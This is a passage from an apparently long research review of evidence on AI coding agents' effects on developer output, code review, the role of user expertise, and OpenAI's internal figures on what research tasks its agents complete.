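where y is a developer's pull requests in a month, α is that developer's usual level, and δ captures whatever affected everyone that month. A is 1 if the developer uses AI that month and 0 if not, C is the number of AI-written lines they had accumulated by the month before, and ε is the remaining variation. The first month of AI use raises output by about 12%. The gain then grows with C, and by April 2026 the two terms add up to 0.38. Since e^0.38 is 1.46, the model attributes 46% more pull requests to AI.

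That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Productive developers also accumulate AI-written lines faster, so their high output may partly explain their heavy AI use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet started, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, and neither clearly rules out no effect. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They are more confident that AI raised the number of pull requests than they are about the size of the increase.

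A public target also gives people a reason to split one change into several. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Developers were active on slightly more days, 15.2 a month compared with 14.1 before, but that accounts for at most a fifth of the increase. He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code accomplished. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, more than new features did, but the researchers did not have the company's bug reports, so they cannot tell whether developers were repairing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

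Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

### Who reviewed the extra code

Across the whole company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table applies the percentages that He and colleagues report to a company that started with 100 pull requests. The results are approximate.

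| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89 | 211 |
| Received a written comment in a human review | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |

Total human review increased, but the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the extra human review was approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, which suggests that commented reviews rose mainly because there were more reviewers.

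Review slowed individual changes. A pull request that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from its first human review to merging than another of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company still reached its target because it let AI tools do more of the reviewing and began approving some changes automatically.

It is unclear whether the company lost anything by insisting less. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These measures don't rule out faults that take months to surface or code that nobody at the company understands well enough to change safely.

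Others want to drop human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster development and people who want a human to remain accountable at every step. StrongDM, a company on the first side, forbids human code review in its instructions to its agents.

### From lines of code to releases

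A pull request is an intermediate step toward released software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI at six stages, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions of a program that users install. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools, and studied more than 100,000 developers.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people using AI without leaving a public trace. They then compared how much each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption had changed from its earlier average. As a check, they did the same for Docker, a programming tool without AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. That is much smaller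 than the effect of agents, but it means some of the apparent effect of AI could come from people adopting new tools when they are about to become busier.

The table shows the estimated increase at each stage. "Supervised agents" work alongside a developer who watches and approves, while "autonomous agents" take a task and return a finished pull request.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
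|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The paper's headline claim that AI raises coding activity by as much as 180% and releases by 30% comes from the sums for commits and releases in the last column. No single group of developers showed a rise of 180%. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted Copilot in 2022, and the agent estimates come from people who adopted agents in 2025. The sum is a reasonable guess at the combined effect of all three kinds of tool, provided their separate effects can be added together.

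The percentages are also averages across people, and the increases were largest for people who had done little before. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined total rises only 11%. For the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits add up to about 90%, half the headline figure.

The estimate for releases is the least reliable. Demirer and colleagues could calculate it only for developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, which excludes most of the sample. For supervised agents, releases increased 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but barely changed among those who adopted Codex or Copilot's supervised agent. The tools may differ, or Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers.

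### Why the gains might shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as review, testing and design. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by G and the further work stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

[θ·G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage responds to the previous stage's output, and σ measures how well more code can make up for a lack of further work. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With those values, doubling one stage's output raises the next stage's by 43%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 59%.

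The losses accumulate over the five steps from lines of code to releases. According to the formula, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which makes sense if agents also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents take over more of those stages.

The model explains how human work could limit output, but it is not direct evidence that review is the limiting step. Demirer and colleagues did not measure time spent on review. The "further work" could just as well be deciding what to build, and agents may write longer code for the same feature, which would inflate the top rows of the table. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and they fitted its two parameters to only five numbers.

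The model also assumes that AI output is worth nothing until a human has reviewed it. By April 2026, about a third of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied received no human review. If that code works, the model overstates how much review limits output, but if faults are building up unnoticed, the company's count of pull requests overstates its gain.

More releases do not guarantee more use, either. About 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether many of the new apps are poor or people have too little time to discover the good ones.

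### Practice or better models

Both studies found that the benefit of agents grew in the months after people adopted them, but the researchers explain this differently. In He and colleagues' model, most of the gain comes with accumulated use, which suggests that developers learn to direct agents. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to better models. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits declined and then levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, and rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

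The timing suggests that better models caused the rise, since learning would not normally produce a sudden one. Demirer and colleagues add that the effect of autocomplete did not grow in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same. That is weaker evidence, because people have much less to learn about accepting a suggested line than about directing an agent. He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. When they ran their test on August 2025, a month with no relevant model release, they found an apparent effect as large as those of real releases. Neither study shows how much of the gain came from people's own skill.

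### Research leaves a different trail

Both studies count software, and research often produces very little of it. A researcher who spends two weeks showing that an idea doesn't work may have made good progress without merging any pull requests. The counts would also include twenty pull requests merged for an experiment that was never worth running, because neither dataset records whether anyone chose the right question.

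The signs of quality the company could observe would also not reveal a plausible but wrong result. In the sparse-attention example, the agent's change has no effect, so the program runs as before. A reviewer might approve the code, nobody would have a reason to undo it, and it would count as one more merged pull request. The error would be in the researcher's conclusion from it. Checking research therefore takes more than reviewing code, and neither study measured how long the rest of the checking takes or whether agents make it faster.

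The nearest evidence comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. Humans usually reviewed these less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull request. The true gap may be larger or smaller, because AI-written code that left no trace counts as human work. Public repositories tend to contain tools and finished code, so they are weak evidence of how carefully researchers check the experiments they run privately.

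## Whether knowing the subject helps people direct agents

Code completion seems to have helped less experienced programmers most. But with agents, most of the evidence suggests that people who know the subject of a task succeed more often and can better explain what the agent did. Most of the advantage comes from knowing something about the subject rather than almost nothing. Experts can still miss serious errors, especially when they hand over a task and barely look at the result.

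### Code completion helped newcomers more

The earlier pattern comes from three experiments in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot only suggested code as people typed. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers access before their colleagues. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that using Copilot raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%, measured in pull requests (95% interval about 6% to 46%). The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was precise enough on its own to rule out a zero effect.

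Microsoft was also the only company that supplied data on developers' tenure and seniority. Copilot raised output by 39% for developers with less than the median tenure and by 13% for the rest. It raised output by 40% for junior developers and by 7% for senior ones. The estimates are noisy. If Copilot helped everyone equally, a tenure gap this large would still arise about one time in five, and a seniority gap this large about one time in eight.

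The pattern is clearer among all employees Microsoft offered Copilot, whether or not they used it. Newer employees completed 15% more pull requests and longer-serving ones 5% fewer, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. But newer employees were more likely to start using Copilot and keep using it, so this comparison reflects both how much the tool helped and how many people used it.

Time at Microsoft is a poor measure of programming experience, because a programmer with twenty years' experience who had joined the year before would count as a newcomer. Copilot may therefore have helped people who did not yet know the company's code, which would fit METR's first trial. The maintainers whom AI slowed down in that trial knew their projects very well, but Becker and colleagues note that they had only moderate experience with AI.

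It isn't clear whether this pattern holds for agents. An agent supplies far more of what a newcomer lacks than a suggested line of code does, so newcomers might gain even more. But a programmer can check a suggested line at a glance, while someone directing an agent has to describe a whole task well and then judge a large result. Both are harder without knowing the subject.

Three kinds of knowledge could affect how well people direct agents. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, such as accounting or statistics. Programming skill is the ability to read and write code. Practice with agents teaches people how to instruct them and when to distrust them. An accountant can have domain expertise without the other two, but most studies measure some mixture of them.

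### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

The largest study of the question is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It includes only interactive sessions, in which a person and Claude take turns. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

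Anthropic had Claude read each transcript and rate the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, rather than asking users what they knew. Claude looked at how precise the user's directions were, what they asked it to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

The rating applies to the task, not the person. A senior engineer asking her first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual case.

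Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at what the user set out to do. A stricter measure, "verified success", also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out the sessions without a clear goal, about 8% of the total. It then compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separated users in software occupations from everyone else.

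| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

"Trouble" means the transcript showed errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user. Anthropic counts a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Experts reached verified success in 15% of troubled sessions and novices in 4%, which suggests that expertise is valuable partly because it helps people correct an agent when something goes wrong.

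Verified success rises by at least 13 percentage points between novice and intermediate, but by no more than five between intermediate and expert. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit and deep specialisation adds a little. That is plausible, because someone who knows roughly how accounts should balance can tell the agent what to check and will notice a total that makes no sense, and the agent can often supply the details.

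But the measures would show a modest gap even if deep expertise mattered a great deal. Partial success is above 90% for intermediate users, so experts have little room to do better. The measures also count success as achieving whatever the user set out to do, so an analyst who asks for the wrong statistical test and gets it scores as well as an expert who asks for the right one. And because Anthropic compares tasks of similar value, the results leave out any advantage experts get from choosing more valuable work. The measures therefore miss much of research judgment, the ability to tell which questions, experiments and results deserve further work. OpenAI says its own people still set its research priorities.

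Experts also got more work out of each instruction. In a typical expert session, one message led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words in a typical novice session. Much of this gap comes from differences in the tasks, the models and the people. After adjusting for these, Anthropic found that each step up the scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times before the adjustment.

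### What a success label can miss

Claude's ratings of expertise and success partly depend on the same behaviour. A user who asks Claude to run the right tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, the session also has hard evidence of success. A novice might get equally good code without leaving that evidence because they didn't know what to test. A session that goes badly for some other reason may also make its user look less competent. Some of the gap in verified success between experts and novices could come from how Claude assigned the labels. The gap in partial success is harder to explain this way because that measure doesn't require hard evidence, but Claude still rated both expertise and success from the same transcript.

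For the same reason, a verified success rate of 33% does not mean that experts failed two thirds of the time. Many people who get what they want close the session without committing anything or saying thank you.

Plausible but wrong results are a more serious problem. If the researcher in the sparse-attention example had committed the faulty code, the session could have counted as a verified success, because the tests passed. The true gap between novices and experts is wider than the table suggests if novices overlook more of these errors, but it could be narrower if experts take on work in which errors are harder to see. Anthropic can't tell which, because it doesn't know whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

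Anthropic checked its classifiers in two ways. Automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions the classifiers labelled as writing or modifying code, and their labels matched a stronger model's on most sessions. The first check confirms only that code changed, and the second would not reveal mistakes that both models make. Anthropic says human labels may also be unreliable because the sessions are often so long and complex.

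### Twenty professionals and a missing column

To judge whether a result is right and whether the person directing the agent understood it, researchers need a task whose pitfalls they already know. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) used a task from a hiring test that had allowed data scientists several days but no AI. In the study, 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. They included five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, and all used GitHub Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

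The instructions explained that the data did not record who had left, and asked participants to construct or simulate the missing column. When Ma and colleagues gave an agent the instructions in a single prompt, it produced a circular model. For example, an agent might label everyone with long hours and many meetings as a leaver, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model would score very well because it was predicting the agent's own rule, but nobody could learn from it who actually leaves. This error is called label leakage, and the models that had it in Ma and colleagues' tests were about 90% accurate or more.

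Two researchers with data-science expertise graded the notebooks, the documents in which participants combined their code, results and explanations. They scored completeness (whether the required parts were there) separately from validity (whether the analysis avoided basic errors). After the session, Ma and colleagues asked participants about the missing column and about what they had built.

Ma and colleagues divided participants into 8 experts and 12 novices based on how they rated their own experience and confidence in seven data-science skills. "Novice" means new to data science, and the group includes four of the five software engineers.

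The novices' notebooks were on average about 15 percentage points more complete than the experts'. Half of the novices produced a program that ran from start to finish with example results, but only two of the eight experts did. Experts scored 59% on validity and novices 50%, a small difference for a sample of 17 notebooks. The difference in understanding was larger, with experts averaging 51% and novices 22%.

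Ma and colleagues summarize the difference as "experts decide, novices approve". Experts more often explored the data, divided the problem into parts and told the agent which method to use, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted what came back. The four participants who both steered the method and gave critical guidance when reviewing were all experts. One designer sent only two messages, asking first for a plan and then whether the prototype met all the requirements. His notebook was 100% complete, but he scored zero on understanding.

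The division is not strict. Three of the nine people who pasted in the instructions were experts, and three experts scored zero on understanding. Experts with low scores left most of the work to the agent. One handed everything to three subagents (agents started by the main agent) and ran out of time before he could review the result.

#### Delegating more meant finishing more and understanding less

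Ma and colleagues rated each session's "observed delegation" from 1, where the agent works autonomously, to 5, where the human is fully involved. Despite the name, a higher score means less delegation. The scores had a rank correlation of −0.59 with completeness and +0.73 with understanding, so people who delegated more tended to finish more of the task but understand less of the result.

The time limit probably explains part of this trade-off. In a 30-minute session, spending 10 minutes exploring the data leaves only 20 for everything else. One data scientist understood everything he was asked about but completed only 12.5% of the notebook. With several days, he might have finished it and understood it just as well.

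Staying involved did not make up for a lack of expertise, at least in a half-hour session. A novice designer spent the whole session asking the agent sensible questions about statistics, but he ended with almost nothing built and could not recall the specifics afterwards.

#### Most experts missed the circular model too

Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 contained label leakage, and none of the people who submitted those 11 noticed it. Four of the six experts who had trained a model submitted notebooks with leakage, as did seven of the nine novices. With so few people, that difference is not evidence that expertise helps. But the only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists, so specialised knowledge may have mattered.

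Common ways of checking did not help. One participant had agents criticise each other's work, and the designer who sent two messages asked the agent to check its own. Both notebooks were complete but contained the leak. Two other designers kept reading the agent's output, one trying to go line by line, but their notebooks scored only 38% on validity. One said she couldn't really pick out problems because she didn't understand what she was reading.

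Participants also reviewed, without AI, a different analysis in which the researchers had planted errors. Seventy percent noticed that it wrongly excluded people who didn't use the product. Nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlations were practically zero (around −0.005). A reader can spot the first error in the description of the method, but has to compare the text with the numbers to find the second.

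Language models can miss such errors too. Ma and colleagues had a model propose scores for the notebooks, and the two human graders then checked all 160. They corrected 15, mostly on the item about label leakage, which the model sometimes failed to identify. Anthropic used a different model for a different purpose, but the same kind of mistake could lead a model to label a session a success when the result is wrong.

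Confidence was a poor guide to quality. Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results afterwards, with a correlation of 0.68, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Novices also tended to overestimate their involvement. Seven of the 12 were less involved than they had said they would be, and none were more involved. However, they had been describing their usual work and may have behaved differently on an unfamiliar task.

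Ma and colleagues present these results as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The sample is small and comes from one company, and the participants rated their own expertise, which they may have misjudged.

### Senior developers accept more of agents' code

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of Cursor users. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) summarises the results for the company that makes Cursor. Junior developers were more likely to accept code completions. Senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents, though the company had expected the opposite. For each standard deviation of additional experience, the acceptance rate for agents' code was about 6% higher relative to the average. If the average were 50%, it would rise to 53%.

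Schulz offers three explanations. Experienced developers may give agents better instructions and background information, which other people could learn to do. They may be more confident that they can judge the code, which could reflect either good judgment or overconfidence. Or they may hand over better-defined tasks, which would mean that their advantage lies in choosing what to delegate.

How experienced developers begin a task gives some support to the first and third explanations. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article about the study, each standard deviation of experience made developers 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before any code. People who planned first also accepted more of the agents' code. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, reports that experienced developers made more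 requests for planning or interpretation, but the increase seems to be in planning alone, because RDEL's separate figures show that requests to explain code fell slightly with experience.

Accepted code may still need changes, as in METR's first trial, and someone who accepts everything has a 100% acceptance rate. Sarkar found no significant change in how often companies reverted merged pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. That makes widespread careless acceptance less likely, but Schulz's summary does not compare junior and senior developers on this point.

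### Subject knowledge, programming skill or practice

None of these studies measured domain expertise, programming skill and practice with agents separately. The table shows what the researchers recorded and which of the three those data mostly reflect.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | What it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Time at Microsoft and seniority | Knowledge of the company's code, and programming skill, when using completions |
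| Anthropic | Claude's rating of expertise at the task | Domain expertise |
| Anthropic | Occupation, inferred from the transcript | Programming skill |
| Ma and colleagues | Self-rated experience of data science, with and without AI | Domain expertise, mixed with practice |
| Sarkar | Years of work experience | Programming skill, mixed with domain expertise |

The best evidence on programming skill is Anthropic's comparison of occupations. Claude inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions and was told not to treat coding itself as evidence of a coding job. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Their rates of partial success were nearly the same, at 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and the gap did not change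 over the seven months.

The five-point gap between occupations is much smaller than the gap of at least 13 points between novice and intermediate users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that knowing the subject matters more than being able to code. That may be right, but occupation is a crude measure of coding skill, since a biologist who uses Claude Code may have been programming for years. The tasks may also differ in difficulty. A lawyer's script to find missing clauses in contracts is probably easier to get right than a change to a large program. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. They may be good at delegating, or they may be more likely to tell Claude that it did what they asked, which counts as evidence of success.

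The study of 20 professionals is consistent with Anthropic's interpretation but is only weak evidence for it. Most of its software engineers could program but were classed as novices in data science, and the only two people who recognised the label leakage were data scientists. According to Alenezi, the common claim that senior engineers adapt more readily to agents is a hypothesis, because controlled studies have produced conflicting results about who benefits.

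Practice with agents is the hardest of the three to isolate. Users who write precise instructions look more expert to Claude, and people may learn to write them by using agents often. Ma and colleagues' measure of expertise includes how often people do data science with AI, so some of their experts' advantage could come from practice. The experienced developers in Sarkar's study may have had more practice too, or they may have applied habits from delegating to people.

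The Copilot experiments come closest to a direct test, although they concern code completions rather than agents. Cui and colleagues compared developers' first three months using Copilot with the period that followed. In a simple before-and-after comparison with other developers, the gain in pull requests grew from 2% to 11%, which is consistent with learning. In the estimates based on random assignment, the gain was about 32% in both periods, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out either substantial learning or none.

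## What OpenAI's researchers hand over and what they keep

OpenAI's researchers know their subject and work with agents all day, so their records show what experienced people choose to delegate. They give agents much of their coding, troubleshooting and experiment monitoring. They say they are still better than agents at choosing ideas, planning experiments and judging results.

OpenAI released its figures in two reports, on 6 September and 18 November 2026. All of them are its own measurements of its own staff and models. The company had reasons to want high numbers, because it sells these agents and had announced in 2025 that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, but it also published some low ones. Fortune (2026) calls the September report unusually granular and notes that it appeared under the company's name, without a named author. Press accounts of the November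 report add details but repeat OpenAI's figures without checking them.

### How OpenAI judged success

In the September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines a task and labels the outcome, to decide whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked. To estimate difficulty, it grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It also used Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks to sort the agents' text by kind of work.

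OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find evidence of the true outcome. In its chart of success over time, it also dropped any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 people. These minimums keep a handful of enthusiasts from producing an apparent jump in success.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result a good deal. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The exclusion probably also tilts the sample towards work that is easy to check, since a decision to ignore an odd result usually leaves no record, unlike a crashed training run.

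OpenAI's classifiers, like those in Anthropic's study, could accept a plausible but wrong result. The time estimates may also be too long, as METR's model-made estimates tended to be. In that case, some of the two-to-four-hour tasks would take a person less than two hours.

"Researcher" has a broad meaning in these figures. It covers everyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

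### What happened to longer tasks

OpenAI estimates that from March to October, agents' autonomous success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under the break-even rule, handing over a three-hour task at a 23% success rate saves time only if instructing the agent and checking its work take less than 41 minutes. At 46%, the limit is 83 minutes.

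According to the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If that was also true in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, the total success rate was more than 26%. Some of the tasks with an intervention would have succeeded anyway, because a researcher may interrupt just to save a few minutes. But the autonomous rate also leaves out tasks where an agent does nearly all of six hours' work and needs one sentence of correction, even though the agent may have saved the researcher most of a day.

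The rise between March and October does not show how much the agents improved. According to Infobae (2026), OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could raise the overall success rate considerably even if the agents did not improve. In OpenAI's figures, agents complete 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. At those rates, a researcher who delegates one monitoring task and nine coding tasks out of every ten would see a success rate of 30%. If she delegated four monitoring tasks and six coding tasks instead, the rate would be 47%.

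The mix changed in roughly this direction. Between January and August, agents' output grew in every category, and OpenAI notes particular increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest reported success rates. But OpenAI also says that researchers increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks, which are probably harder. Better agents probably account for some of the increase, since researchers would otherwise have little reason to trust them with more work. Measuring how much would require giving the March and October agents the same tasks.

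### Which kinds of work agents complete

The table combines figures from OpenAI's November report with figures from press accounts. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the rates for technical questions and for training environments, the simulated tasks models practise on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives the August to October rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure.

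| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

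Agents do worst at writing code, although they are known for it. Code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system and run fast, and a small mistake can break it, whereas an answer to a technical question only has to help the person who asked. METR's first trial found agents struggling with large, mature programs for reasons similar to those that make serving code hard.

The 79% for monitoring is less impressive if most training runs go smoothly, because an agent does its job on those runs by reporting that nothing happened. The overall rate could be high even if agents missed many of the runs that go wrong, and a researcher deciding whether to stop watching would want to know how often agents notice those.

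The 58% for analysis is probably the least certain figure in the table. It's easy to check whether a training run started, but an analysis can look finished and still have the wrong conclusion. The classifier would need to understand the experiment to detect that error.

Other evidence supports the high rate for technical help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. Researchers would probably have gone back to asking colleagues if the agents' answers had often been useless.

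### How many agents one person directs

Most of OpenAI's researchers were running several agents at once by mid-October, and more than 10% ran at least 16, according to iXBT. In the September report, such counts are daily peaks and include subagents, so a person counted as running 16 agents may be directing only four tasks, each with one agent and three subagents.

Even so, agents now run for far more hours than anyone could watch. In October, they averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising would have less than 11 minutes for each hour of agent time. In May, the average was about half an agent-workday, and she could have watched everything. Researchers must now decide which agents' work to check closely, and that decision may matter as much as the instructions they write.

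Agents' use of computing has also grown quickly. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used just over $600 worth a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. A researcher at the 90th percentile used just over $7,000, $11,000 and $23,000. That was about 12 times the median in August, 7 times in September and 10 times in October. The ratio shows no steady trend yet, although its rise between September and October fits OpenAI's statement that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead.

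### Whether the research itself is faster

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, because heavy use doesn't prove that agents are worth their cost, especially when researchers don't pay for them. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in answer to a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

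If everyone on a team contributes equally, accepting the first trade means that 60 people with these agents are worth as much as 100 without them. That implies a value gain of about 1.7 times, which is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR's survey of technical workers found. However, both figures are self-reported, and the trade at OpenAI was hypothetical. In another internal poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Those 28 people are a small part of the organisation and may not be typical.

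Researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, which would allow more experiments even without agents. It expects overall progress to lag behind measures like this one, because research has many possible bottlenecks and the tasks agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time.

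The November report also compares OpenAI's progress with an outside measure. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the leading models is 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is weak evidence of acceleration because the two indexes use different benchmarks and, according to iXBT, OpenAI has warned that its models score higher on the internal version.

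### Naam's reading of the September data

OpenAI presented its September figures as a sign of rapid change, but Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thought they showed how little agents can yet do alone. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he points out that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that length was about the same in July as over the whole period from January.

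Naam compares this with METR's benchmark, on which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had an 80% success rate on coding tasks of about three hours. Extrapolating from other benchmark scores, he estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would manage about four hours on METR's tasks, 16 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's research. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. To do research without people, agents would have to complete many tasks in a row. With an 86% success rate per task, they would complete ten in a row about 22% of the time if nobody corrected any errors.

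At first this seems hard to square with the November report, in which success on tasks of several hours roughly doubled. But both can be true. METR calculates its time horizons by fitting a curve of the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task would take a person, and b measures how quickly success falls each time the task's length doubles. OpenAI's two groups of longer tasks give just enough information for a rough version of the calculation. It treats the tasks in each group as if they all had a length near the middle, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

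| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at which agents succeed half the time more than doubles, while the length at which they succeed 80% of the time hardly changes and stays close to Naam's 15 minutes. The curve has become flatter, so agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are very uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the last number in the table would be 24 minutes, but the 50% figure would change by only about five minutes.

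The flat curve also suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling a task's length would square its success rate, and 46% would fall to 21%. The actual rate was 35%. Agents may be able to do some tasks at almost any length but fail at others even when they are short, which would fit the large differences between kinds of work. Researchers may also hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to succeed.

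Naam's comparison with METR's benchmark probably exaggerates the gap. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and an automatic test. A researcher who can answer an agent's question in ten seconds has no reason to write everything down beforehand, and her answer may count as an intervention. Classifier errors also matter most when success rates are high. If agents complete 95% of short tasks, but one success in ten is mislabeled or includes an intervention the agent didn't need, the measured autonomous rate would be 85.5%, almost exactly what OpenAI found.

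Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His claim that agents do worse on real research than on benchmarks is still reasonable, but the factor of 16 shouldn't be taken literally.

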